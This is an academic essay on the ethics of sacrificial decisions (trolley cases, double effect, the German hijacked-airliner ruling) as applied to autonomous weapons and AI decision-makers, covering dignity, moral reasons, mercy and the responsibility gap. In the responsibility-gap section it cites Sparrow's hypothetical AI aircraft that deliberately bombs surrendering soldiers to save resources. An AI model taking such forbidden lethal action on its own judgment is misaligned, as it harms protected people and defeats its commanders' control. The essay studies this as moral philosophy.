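*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) challenges Foot's explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander standing beside a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody but lets five people die, so turning the trolley means killing one person to save others, as the judge would. Yet most people who think the driver may steer away from the five think the bystander may turn the trolley too. According to *Thought experiment 10* (Edmonds, 2025), however, people usually think it would be wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even if that were the only way to stop it.

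Judith Thomson, an American philosopher, suggested that the bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, without doing anything to that person that itself violates their rights. Pushing a man off a bridge is such a violation. Thomson also imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would hit them from the other side if the one person's body did not stop it. Saving the five now depends on the one person being there, as it does in the footbridge case, but Thomson could not believe that a few extra yards of track made so much moral difference.

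The V-1 deception looks much like turning the trolley, with the British ministers as the bystanders, and it would have been permissible by Thomson's 1985 reasoning. But in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she changed her mind, arguing that the bystander must leave the switch alone because people who would not give up their own lives for the five are not entitled to make a stranger do so. The ministers worked in Whitehall, so they would have been sending the danger away from themselves.

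### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Catholic theologians developed a different test, the doctrine of double effect, which depends on what a person intends. In its usual form, it permits an act with both a good and a bad effect only if four conditions hold. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad. Michael Walzer added that soldiers must try to reduce the harm to civilians, even at some risk to themselves.

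An officer who destroys a rocket launcher next to a family's house can meet all these conditions. The launcher is a proper target, the officer wants it to stop firing, and the family's deaths do nothing to stop it. Foot's test for a side effect is whether the agent would still need the death if the victim survived. If the man on the track escapes, the tram driver has no reason to kill him, but a judge whose victim survives hanging has to kill him some other way. The family's deaths pass this test as a side effect, because the officer would be glad to learn that they had been out. The remaining questions are how many people the launcher threatens and whether the strike could wait until the house is empty.

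Bombing a city's residents until their government surrenders fails the test, however many lives an early peace would save. The attack forces a surrender through the terror that the deaths cause, so it would achieve nothing if everyone escaped. A machine that minimised total expected harm would treat this attack and the strike on the launcher alike if each killed 100 civilians and prevented 1,000 deaths, because expected harm doesn't depend on how the deaths come about.

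The V-1 deception passes the test of double effect. Lying to an enemy is an accepted part of war, and the deaths in the suburbs were not intended, since the plan would have worked best if every bomb had landed in an empty field. The expected saving of lives also seems important enough to justify the harm. Anyone who thinks the ministers were right to refuse the plan therefore needs another reason, such as the duty of equal protection.

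Foot had once found the doctrine convincing but came to think that intention mattered little. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. This is a problem for the officer too, because the family beside the launcher is in much the same position as that patient. The family has just as strong a claim not to be killed even if the enemy put them in danger by placing the launcher there, or if no war could be fought without such strikes.

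It can also be hard to say what somebody intends. In another of Foot's examples, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while flood water rises behind him, and the explorers trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. If they use it on him, they can't claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber could similarly claim that the civilians only needed to seem dead until the war was over. Most defenders of the doctrine reply that some effects are too close to what a person aims at to count as unintended, but they have not agreed on how close an effect must be.

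### Whether the numbers count

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that it is better to save five people than one if nothing else is at stake. John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his version of the drug case, David needs the whole supply and five strangers need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance of survival. He argued that each of the five stands to lose one life, as David does, so nobody suffers the combined loss of five lives.

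Elizabeth Anscombe had made a related point ten years earlier in a short reply to Foot's essay. She argued that a doctor who gives the full dose to the single patient wrongs none of the five. None of them can say the drug was owed to him, because the patient who received it needed it just as much. The patients would have a complaint only if the doctor had let the drug go to waste. Anscombe thought that saving more people was a good reason to choose the five, but that it did not oblige the doctor to do so.

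The main reply, which Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed, is meant to avoid adding lives together. When one person's life is set against another's, the two claims balance and a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses the coin, the newcomer can fairly complain of having counted for nothing. The extra claim should therefore break the tie. Critics such as Michael Otsuka answer that the newcomer breaks the tie only in combination with the person already there, so the argument still relies on addition. They may be right, but the newcomer's complaint still seems stronger than anything David could say in favour of the coin.

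Taurek allowed an exception that covers much of what governments do. If a volcano threatens an island, the captain of the islanders' rescue ship should go to the larger group, because the ship serves all of them and each would have wanted that policy beforehand. The same is true of a country's air defences, so even Taurek would not have their operators toss a coin between protecting a crowded district and a sparsely populated one. Foreign civilians have no share in those defences, so the exception does not explain why their deaths should be added up too.

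### The hijacked airliner

A German court has given one of the most careful official refusals to trade lives. In January 2003 an armed man in a hijacked aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without a fight. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 were still recent, and Germany passed an Aviation Security Act in January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if, in the circumstances, it had to be assumed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. The air force first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft.

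Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void. One ground was that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in disaster relief. The more important ground combined the right to life with human dignity, which the constitution makes inviolable. A state that respects dignity may not treat people as mere objects. Passengers on a hijacked plane are already helpless in the hijackers' hands. The judges reasoned that if the state shoots them down, it treats them as objects too, because it decides by itself whether they will live and kills them as a means to save others.

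The judges dismissed the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding as "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because the constitution protects every life equally, however little of it is left, and because nobody on the ground could be sure how the flight would end. A pilots' association had testified that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, so people would usually have to guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. The cabin crews' organisation added that the situation on board could change within seconds. The state also had a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows.

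Shooting down a plane with only hijackers aboard would not violate their dignity. They can turn back at any time, and the state respects them as people by holding them responsible for their choices.

Foot, by contrast, thought it could be reasonable to kill someone who was doomed anyway. In one version of the cave story, the fat man's head is inside, so he will drown with the others if they do nothing. Foot thought it reasonable to use the dynamite, since he will die either way and the others need not. But she admitted that real life seldom offers such certainty. For example, Dudley and Stephens, two sailors adrift without food, killed and ate their cabin boy, and a ship rescued them soon afterwards.

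The court's argument from uncertainty is therefore strong. Its argument from dignity is meant to hold even when the forecast is certain, but it is harder to accept in that case, because people on the ground would have to die so that the passengers could live a few minutes longer. The state would also not quite be killing the passengers as a means, since their deaths do nothing to stop the plane, which would be easier to shoot down if it were empty. Under the doctrine of double effect, their deaths are a side effect, and if the constitution forbade side effects of this kind in war, it would also forbid the strike on the launcher. The judges avoided that result by confining their ruling to operations outside a state of war. They also left open whether citizens might owe their lives to the community when attackers are trying to destroy the state.

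### When constraints give way

Foot, too, left open what we should do when a great many lives are at stake. Threshold deontologists answer that the constraint against killing the innocent holds until breaking it would save enough people. A utilitarian would permit killing one innocent person to save as few as two others, an absolutist would not permit it to save any number, and a threshold deontologist might permit it only to save at least 1,000.

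Larry Alexander argues in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such figure is arbitrary. If *N* is 1,000, the killing is murder while 999 people are in danger but becomes permissible when one more enters the area, even though nothing about the victim has changed. An official could even make the killing permissible by deliberately putting an extra person at risk.

Defenders reply that many real boundaries are blurred. No single hair makes the difference between a bald man and one who isn't, but some men are certainly bald. On this view, the reason against killing an innocent person is very strong, but at some point other reasons outweigh it. This is a fair answer for a person who has to judge an extreme case, but it does not help an engineer, who has to give the software a specific number even without being able to say why it should be 1,000 rather than 900.

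They will also have to decide how to weigh probabilities. If a one-in-ten chance of saving 10,000 people counts as saving 1,000, a small chance of preventing an enormous catastrophe will pass any threshold. In a war between nuclear powers, somebody could claim that almost any atrocity has such a chance.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that a government may attack innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and exceptionally horrifying, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. He set no numerical threshold. He thought Britain met this standard early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and the country had little to strike back with except bombers. Britain no longer met it once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting on its side, so he judged the destruction of Dresden in 1945 simply wrong. In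 his view, even leaders who act in a real supreme emergency bear guilt for the killing. The flying bombs did not come close to creating such an emergency, because the Allies were winning by the summer of 1944.

Walzer's standard is less mechanical than a threshold, but somebody still has to judge how near and how horrifying the danger is. Governments at war are quick to believe that their nation's existence is at stake, and both sides may believe it at once. Walzer also gives special weight to the survival of a political community, and it is not clear why a government may kill innocent people to save a small nation but not to save the same number of unconnected strangers.

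### A machine that has no duties

Constraints are usually understood as duties, and existing machines have none. The philosopher Linda Eggert explores the consequences in *Autonomised Harming* (2023). On the standard view, a right is violated only when somebody breaches a duty, so a falling boulder violates nobody's rights. It might seem that nobody wrongs a civilian killed by an autonomous weapon either, though Eggert finds it inadequate to call such a death bad luck. But she thinks that part of what makes it wrong to push the man off the footbridge may be the pusher's willingness to use somebody as a tool, which would be missing if a robot pushed him. So an act that no person may perform might become permissible when a machine performs it, a possibility Eggert calls "perverting permissibility".

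Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves accept some of this. As Woollard reports their argument, robots lack the conscious beliefs and desires that action requires, and are closer to earthquakes than to people. Nothing a robot does can be wrong, but its effects can still be good or bad, so the best robots would maximise good effects. This does not show that people may build such robots, since Talbot and his colleagues see little difference between killing a woman called Agatha and designing a machine that will kill her. They do think that building the robots can be permissible under certain kinds of uncertainty. *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that includes their chapter, also stresses that the people who create such robots remain moral agents.

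Woollard reaches a different result by starting from the victim. In Woollard's example, a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. It can stop, in which case the passenger dies, or drive over the pedestrian. Surely it should stop, just as a human driver should, because the pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian no matter who or what is driving. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a shorter piece on the same subject, Woollard admits that the exact form of this constraint is unsettled.

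Woollard also points out that the freedom not to rescue does not extend so easily to self-driving cars. People have that freedom because their bodies are their own. An empty car has no such claim, so it could reasonably be required to wreck itself to prevent a death. The same would apply to an uncrewed military vehicle, which would be under the same limits on killing as a soldier but would have less justification for not rescuing someone.

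The simplest answer is that the constraints bind whoever programs or deploys the machine. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, hold that only these human choices need justifying, and that what the machine does once it is beyond anyone's control does not. On this view, commanders can't avoid the constraints by using machines, because a commander who sends drones to terrorise a city has terrorised it. The constraints can also cover people who do nothing. Warren Quinn imagined a passenger on a train to rescue five people who sees a man on the track and decides not to pull the cord because stopping would take too long. Quinn held that this passenger does harm rather than merely allowing it. An officer supervising an autonomous weapon who watches it approach a crowded house and chooses not to stop it is in a similar position.

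But Francis and Karhu also argue that people may sometimes program a machine to do what no person may do. Suppose three unconscious patients have a disease that will kill two of them. A drug would save those two but kill the third. A doctor who knows which patient would survive without the drug may not give it, since that would be killing one person to save two. But if someone must program a medical robot before anyone can tell which patient that is, giving the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three, and programming the robot to give it seems permissible.

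Johann Frick rejects this kind of reasoning. He thinks that every stage of a procedure must be justifiable to each person at the time, including the stages that a machine carries out. Otherwise a doctor would be allowed to start an automatic process that picks ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery and kills them in medical experiments that cure the other ninety. This would be monstrous even if it improved every child's prospects in advance. Francis and Karhu reply by imagining a button that kills ten of the children at random, after which doctors learn the cure from their bodies. Every stage after the button is pressed is justifiable, yet pressing it is just as bad. They conclude that the wrong lies in killing children to use their bodies, which seems right. It also means that improving everyone's chances in advance does not always justify killing, so not knowing who will die would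 not excuse a plan to bomb civilians into surrender.

Their argument does not fit most attacks in war, even when the deaths are side effects. The robot was more likely to save each patient than to kill them, but a family living beside an enemy launcher usually gains nothing from a strike that protects people across the border. The family faces that danger whether or not the programmer knows who they are. The argument fits the V-1 case better, but only if the rule was settled before the bombs began to fall.

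Francis and Karhu also argue from deterrence. If police robots were known to answer every kidnapping with overwhelming force, killing the hostages too, kidnappings might stop. Similarly, an army could announce that its weapons will ignore human shields, so that the enemy has no reason to use any. But an enemy might not believe the announcement, and the army would then have arranged in advance to kill the people used as shields.

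Designers must take moral constraints into account even if machines will hardly ever face such choices. Francis and Karhu suppose that each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of meeting a case in which killing somebody would do the most good. If a company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them ever meets one is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045 per cent. An army that buys drones in similar numbers has the same problem.

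If the constraints bind the people who deploy a machine, those people have to turn the constraints into instructions for it. Eggert suggests a rule based on the victims' rights, such as never killing civilians, but that would also rule out the strike on the launcher. A narrower rule would reject any plan that works only if civilians die. To apply it, the software could rerun its forecast assuming that all the civilians escape. The strike would still destroy the launcher, but the terror bombing would achieve nothing, so the rule would reject only the bombing. This test would work only if people could tell what the machine's goal was, and Eggert doubts that they always could. If a weapon destroys a factory and kills the people next door, its records may not show which of the two was the goal.

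Eggert also thinks the rules for autonomous weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers. A soldier who kills an innocent person under duress, or without time to find out who they were, may be at least partly excused. These excuses don't apply to a machine, and they hardly apply to the engineers who wrote its instructions months earlier in an office.

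## Objections to a machine being the one who decides

Suppose engineers built all these constraints into a machine, so that it struck the launcher exactly when a conscientious commander would. The family next door would die either way. Many lawyers, philosophers and campaigners believe it would still matter that a machine had made the choice.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, separated this worry from doubts about the technology. Heyns (2017) asked "can they do it?", meaning whether machines can obey the rules of distinction and proportionality, and "should they do it?", meaning whether robots should have power over life and death. Even if engineers one day proved that a machine obeys the rules, that would not answer the second question.

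### Respect for the person killed

Heyns thought that giving robots the power to decide to kill might violate the right to dignity as well as the right to life. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), likewise holds that a process that cannot grasp what a life is must not kill a person. On this view, whoever decides to kill must understand what the victim will lose, because otherwise the killer treats the victim as a thing. According to Human Rights Watch, robots could not fully appreciate the value of a human life or the significance of its loss.

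ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* describes the origin of a "Principle of Human Control", which reserves the decision to kill for people. The principle is consistent with the laws of war and with human rights law, but it may not follow from either, because nobody had previously needed to consider trusting a machine with that decision. Campaigners against autonomous weapons may therefore be unable to use existing law to persuade someone who does not already accept the principle.

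Much of the campaign concerns weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on them in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December. The ICRC (2026) reported with regret that a United Nations conference two weeks earlier had failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites the ban on anti-personnel landmines as a precedent, because these mines also use a sensor to attack people.

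A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover most sacrificial decisions. An autonomous weapon that destroys the rocket launcher targets an object and kills the family only as a side effect. A machine that redirected an enemy's flying bombs by feeding false reports to the enemy's spies would not be firing a weapon at all. The ban would mainly protect enemy soldiers, although the idea that machines should not decide who lives or dies applies at least as strongly to the family. The campaign group Article 36 supported a ban on targeting people, but warned in *Targeting people* (2019) that it would not be enough.

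The usual reply is that war already kills people in ways that show them no more respect than a machine would. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus develops this reply most fully in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), which compares an autonomous weapon that hunts enemy soldiers with a mortar crew firing at enemy positions. The crew does not choose which soldier the shell will hit, and afterwards nobody may know why one soldier died and another lived. With the autonomous weapon, a person has decided to attack enemy soldiers, and the machine only selects one of them. Leveringhaus doubts that being selected this way is any more insulting than being hit by the shell.

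Critics could answer that the mortar crew at least know what it is to lose a life, because they could lose their own. But during the war over Kosovo, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates they had been given, and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was at the front of the pilots' minds. The same is presumably true of a terrified soldier who shoots at a shape in a doorway. The soldier can recognise a person, though, and we can blame him for failing to.

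Landmines are a poor comparison for defenders of autonomous weapons, because many people think mines are wrong for a similar reason. The philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote in *Killer Robots* (2007) that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. Artillery and high-altitude bombing are better comparisons, since few people other than pacifists reject them altogether. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity or none of them do.

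This reply is more convincing for soldiers than for civilians. A soldier may have no complaint that the machine picked him, since he and everyone around him were legitimate targets. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins disagree even about soldiers. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they argue that enemies in war are bound by a "martial contract", which an army breaks if it sends machines that cannot understand the value of life. Even if they are wrong, the people who die in a sacrificial decision are often civilians, who have agreed to no such contract. If a machine had moved the danger to Croydon, telling a family there that they were in the wrong place at the wrong time would not answer their complaint.

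But people can reduce a family in Croydon to a number too. Findlater Stewart's staff did so when they estimated the deaths that the V-1 deception would prevent. The estimate then went to ministers, who thought about the people in the suburbs and refused. It seems valuable that somebody who understood the loss could consider it before the deception went ahead. The dignity objection is persuasive as a demand for this kind of consideration when there is time for it, as there was in 1944. It is much weaker against a gun that has three seconds to stop a missile, because no person could consider anything in that time.

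Better sensors and forecasts do not weaken the dignity objection. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* recommends it to campaigners partly for this reason, because the argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians is open to "technological fixes" and suggests that using machines to attack soldiers is acceptable. The drawback is that people who treat the dignity objection as absolute must uphold it no matter how many lives the machine would save. The German judges of 2006 accepted a similar consequence in the case of the hijacked airliner, although a human minister would have given that order. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for letting machines choose targets is stronger than critics usually allow, but still defends the sense that something is wrong with it.

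### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Bradley Strawser thinks armies have a duty to use remotely piloted drones, but he and two other philosophers, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, have argued against autonomous ones. They offered two objections that were meant to hold however good the technology became.

The first objection concerns moral judgement. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs it in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) as follows: a machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can reduce that judgement to a complete set of instructions, nobody can do this, and so no machine can exercise moral judgement. Purves and his colleagues support the claim that nobody can do this by drawing on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtly we drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy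 goes further and denies that general principles play any part in moral judgement, which he thinks always responds to the details of the case.

Danaher found the argument doubtful even in 2015, because programmers can have a machine infer its own principles from many examples instead of writing the principles down. Language models have since made this reply much stronger. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including much argument about right and wrong, and can discuss why a promise might not bind in an emergency even though nobody wrote a rule for it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also calls the picture of AI as a follower of fixed rules outdated.

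A defender of the argument could say that a language model is still a program, so its judgement consists of instructions spread over billions of numbers. But McDowell was writing about codes that a person could draw up and apply. If billions of numbers that nobody can read also count as a code, it is no longer obvious that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a code.

The argument does hold against a machine that minimises total harm, because such a machine follows a single short rule. The rule, applied mechanically, permits bombing a city's residents into surrender whenever this is forecast to minimise total harm, which is just the kind of case McDowell had in mind. An engineer could let a language model decide when to make exceptions to the rule, but the machine would then no longer be a harm-minimiser, and its commander would find it harder to predict which sacrifices it would make.

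Purves and his colleagues also object that people who kill in war must do so for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all, since that requires something like beliefs about what counts in favour of an action. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who always obeys the laws of war but does not care whether anyone lives or dies. Some men like this will inevitably get into any army, but Purves and his colleagues think a government policy of recruiting them in large numbers would be much more disturbing.

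Their critics point out that ordinary soldiers do not always act for good reasons. In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, the philosopher Garry Young argues that a weapon that cannot kill for bad reasons is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, kill for good ones. By this standard, only an ideal army would be better than the machines. Young also raises the possibility that the weapon expresses its commander's reasons and so needs none of its own.

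Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over a thousand attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. The soldier's better motives hardly seem to make up for 150 more mistaken attacks, some of which would kill innocent people. Purves and his colleagues regard the machine's lack of right reasons as a serious objection, but accept that a large enough moral advantage can outweigh it.

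The objection has an odd consequence, which Purves and his colleagues accept. A landmine improved to detonate under soldiers but not children would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would face an objection that an ordinary mine avoids because it chooses nothing. They agree that sparing the children might well matter more, but one might reasonably wonder whether the objection counts against the improved mine at all.

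Models that reason in words complicate this objection but don't defeat it. A model might write that a house probably has a family in it, that the launcher will still be there at noon, and that the strike should therefore wait. If acting for a reason only requires that the consideration guide the choice, a model could do so, provided that the written reasoning really produced the recommendation. But if it requires caring about the family, the writing is very little evidence, since a person who doesn't care about others can also write a good essay on ethics.

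Philosophers disagree about what it means to act for a reason, so even impressive performance may never settle whether a machine does. This matters less for sacrificial decisions than it seems to. We would think worse of an officer who enjoyed killing the family next to the launcher than of one who was sick at the thought, but if the same strike was justified for one, it was probably justified for the other. Motives matter more when we decide whom to trust with the next decision, because a person who cares is more likely to notice when the usual reasoning has gone wrong.

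### Declining a permitted sacrifice

A person who cares can refuse. Leveringhaus rejects the dignity objection but bases his own objection on this possibility. Soldiers have often failed to fire on the enemy even under orders, and he thinks human agency in war consists in being able to refuse. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a target, it will carry out its programming, and whoever launched it can no longer change their mind.

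He says that refusing need not be a duty. Enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, so killing them wrongs nobody. But rights are only part of morality, and pity or mercy can make it better to spare someone whom it is permissible to kill. Robert Graves held his fire when he saw the enemy soldier bathing, although no rule required him to. He then handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man.

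The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar point about courts. A defendant can appeal to a human judge's sympathies and ask for more than the letter of the law allows, whereas a computer's verdict is impersonal and settled in advance. People about to die in an air strike can rarely appeal to anyone, but a person in the chain of command can still imagine what they would say.

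Machines can refuse in a narrower sense. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, would block attacks that the rules forbid. But Leveringhaus is concerned with people who hold back from attacks that the rules allow, and a governor that checks only whether an attack is lawful would let all of those attacks proceed.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, explains why an army might not want to build a weapon capable of mercy. A machine able to reflect on its instructions and reject them could reject any of them, so its commanders could not rely on it. If engineers limited its refusals to cases they approved of, those refusals would be programming rather than mercy. This is a real difficulty for armies, but it is not unique to machines, because the millions of people armies already employ can also disobey.

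Leveringhaus sees limits to his own argument. Modern weapons have already made second thoughts difficult. A bomber pilot at 15,000 feet still has to press the button, but differs less from an autonomous weapon than first appears. And because an army does not owe its enemies mercy, saving enough lives could justify giving it up. Leveringhaus concludes that the expected saving of lives must be high, and that those who want to use autonomous weapons have to show that it is.

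Mercy is also harder to justify when it puts other people at risk. Sparing a single enemy soldier might prolong the war slightly, but that harm is small and speculative. Suppose instead that a commander cannot bear to kill the 20 civilians beside the launch site, though waiting carries a 30 per cent chance that 200 people will die elsewhere. Those 200 deserve his pity as much as the 20 do, and he may be refusing to strike because he can picture only the 20. People who admire refusal in war should acknowledge that it can result from this failure of imagination.

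The ability to refuse is still worth keeping because rules and forecasts leave things out, and a person's reluctance is sometimes the only sign that they have. When the War Cabinet considered the V-1 plan, the figures did not account for what the government owed to south London, and ministers raised that question because the plan made them uncomfortable. A commander with the same discomfort might delay a strike until the family left for work, an option missing from the comparison between striking now and waiting indefinitely. Better software could list such alternatives, so this part of the case for human refusal will weaken as machines improve. The argument that mercy is valuable for its own sake will not, but it is the part most easily outweighed when many lives are at stake.

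### Who would answer for the deaths

If no person could have refused to carry out an attack, it may be unclear whom to blame for it. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* makes the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a *responsibility gap*, in which no person can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths.

Sparrow starts from the claim that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without anybody accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals, and armies that expect no prosecutions will probably behave worse.

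Sparrow then imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Its sensors are working and its orders are clear. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so he asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

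The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

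Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, which have little autonomy. But a more advanced weapon would choose its own targets, and its orders would influence its actions without determining them. The more the weapon chose for itself, the less fair it would be to punish an officer for the result.

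The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that being responsible means being a fitting object of punishment, and that punishment has to make the guilty suffer. We could dismantle the aircraft, but a bereaved family would hardly feel that justice had been done. If a machine could suffer in a way that deserved our sympathy, it would be a person, and its destruction in battle would be as bad as a soldier's death. The army would then gain nothing by sending it instead of a soldier.

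Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make choices that no commander fully controls but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He expects AI weapons to remain between simple tools and full moral agents for the foreseeable future, acting independently enough to excuse their commanders but unable to be held responsible themselves. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to their victims or to the officers who take the blame.

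Most replies try to put the responsibility back on people. Leveringhaus points out that commanders who launch an unpredictable weapon know this about it. They can't foresee that it will bomb a particular column at a particular moment, but they can foresee that it may do something terrible, and they expose everyone in the area to that risk. If the risk was unreasonable, they acted recklessly and are to blame. Schieman similarly argues in *The Soldier's Share* that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

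The charge of recklessness is convincing for the weapons that armies could field now, but it depends on the weapon being unreliable. Suppose a future system makes a grave error once in 10,000 attacks, its designers tested it thoroughly, and a commander uses it exactly as instructed. If it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, nobody has been reckless. Improving the machine would therefore make it harder to blame anyone for such deaths, even though fewer would occur.

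Defenders of the weapon could call the bombing an accident, like the failure of a well-made fuse. Sparrow accepts that wars contain accidents for which nobody is responsible, and he objects only to weapons whose nature makes this typical. But in his example, the surrendering soldiers died because the machine selected them. Whether that was a decision or a malfunction depends on what we think a machine is. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both Sparrow's argument and the right-reasons objection, and argues that these weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

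Leveringhaus also questions whether killing in war always requires a responsible killer. On one view, killing is permissible because the target has become liable to attack by contributing to an unjust threat. That might justify killing an enemy gunner, but it can't justify killing the family beside the launcher or the residents of Croydon, who have done nothing to make themselves liable. The demand that somebody answer for the deaths is therefore strongest in sacrificial decisions.

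States can take responsibility for some of the deaths their machines cause. In 2012 Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant, left his base in Afghanistan without permission, went on a shooting rampage and was charged with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated those affected, even though he had acted outside the chain of command, and Leveringhaus sees no reason why a state could not do the same for its machines. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing about the drone deaths in Ukraine, has also called for rules that reach beyond individual human intent. Compensation gives families some redress, but Bales also stood trial. A state that paid compensation for its machines' killings but never punished anyone might come to treat the payments as a running cost.

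The Gradient's essay argues that a robot could be a fitting target of blame if it responded appropriately when people blamed it, and that armies have reason to want such a robot, because one that makes mistakes needs to learn from human criticism. This is a sensible way to correct machines, but the relatives of the dead soldiers might not accept that a corrected machine had answered for what it did.

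The gap is also narrower for a deliberate sacrifice than for the crime Sparrow describes. Nobody ordered the aircraft in his example to bomb prisoners. But a government that instructs a machine to minimise total harm has authorised it to let some people die for the sake of others. Ministers could not excuse themselves by saying they had no idea it would choose Croydon, because they knew it would choose somebody. Bellaby argues more generally that a weapon acting within its programming remains an instrument of its operators' will, so they are responsible even for decisions they could not control or reasonably predict. He regards this as a reason against such weapons, because it places a heavy moral burden on people who had no say in the particular attack.

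But it can be hard to know whether a sacrifice was wrong. Suppose the machine destroys the launch site, killing 20 civilians, and captured papers later show that the enemy had no plans to fire. The strike may have been reasonable given a 30 per cent risk of a launch, or the machine may have had no good grounds for that figure. An inquiry can ask a general what he knew and why he believed it. If nobody can follow the machine's forecast, the inquiry may not be able to tell whether the strike was a bad decision or just unlucky, and it needs to know that before it can look for someone to blame.

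*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes that someone agree to take responsibility for a machine's decisions. Oversight bodies would have this role when governments use AI to decide whether to go to war. This partly answers Sparrow's worry, because blaming people who accepted the job knowing what it involved is not obviously unfair. A cabinet minister can resign over a civil servant's mistake on the same principle. But unless the oversight body has the power to reject the machine's recommendations, its members will be answering for choices they could not prevent.

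The political theorist Elke Schwarz would probably find even that too procedural. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to other people, who must count as human beings and not as data points. Schwarz complains that governments and researchers have reduced responsibility to designing systems that comply with the law, although what is lawful is not always ethical. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log may show which sensor reading led to which strike even if nobody has accounted for the strike. The paper also stresses that leaders in war often have no clean option, and that even the best available choice leaves a moral burden.

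Walzer thought that leaders bear guilt even for killings that a supreme emergency justifies. A machine cannot bear that guilt, however accurate it becomes. People can bear it only for what they have actually decided, so it matters how much they decide before the machine takes over. A minister who merely switched the system on can tell a bereaved family little more than that it was working. If ministers had decided in advance how much each kind of death should count, and recorded that decision, the family would at least have a human choice to question.

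## The proposal that people set the weights and the machine applies them

David Omand, the former head of GCHQ, proposes that military commanders decide in advance how much each consideration should count, and record those choices. An autonomous weapon would then apply these moral weights in battle. He makes the proposal in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026.

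### Explicit weights

Omand says that before approving an attack, an officer must judge whether the target is lawful, how reliable the intelligence is, what the attack would achieve and how many civilians it would probably kill. The officer must also consider whether there is a less harmful way to achieve the same thing, or time to wait. Omand calls these "weighted trade-offs between competing values", such as military effect against civilian harm, or confidence against time pressure. He thinks a trained AI system could make the same trade-offs using weights a commander has assigned.

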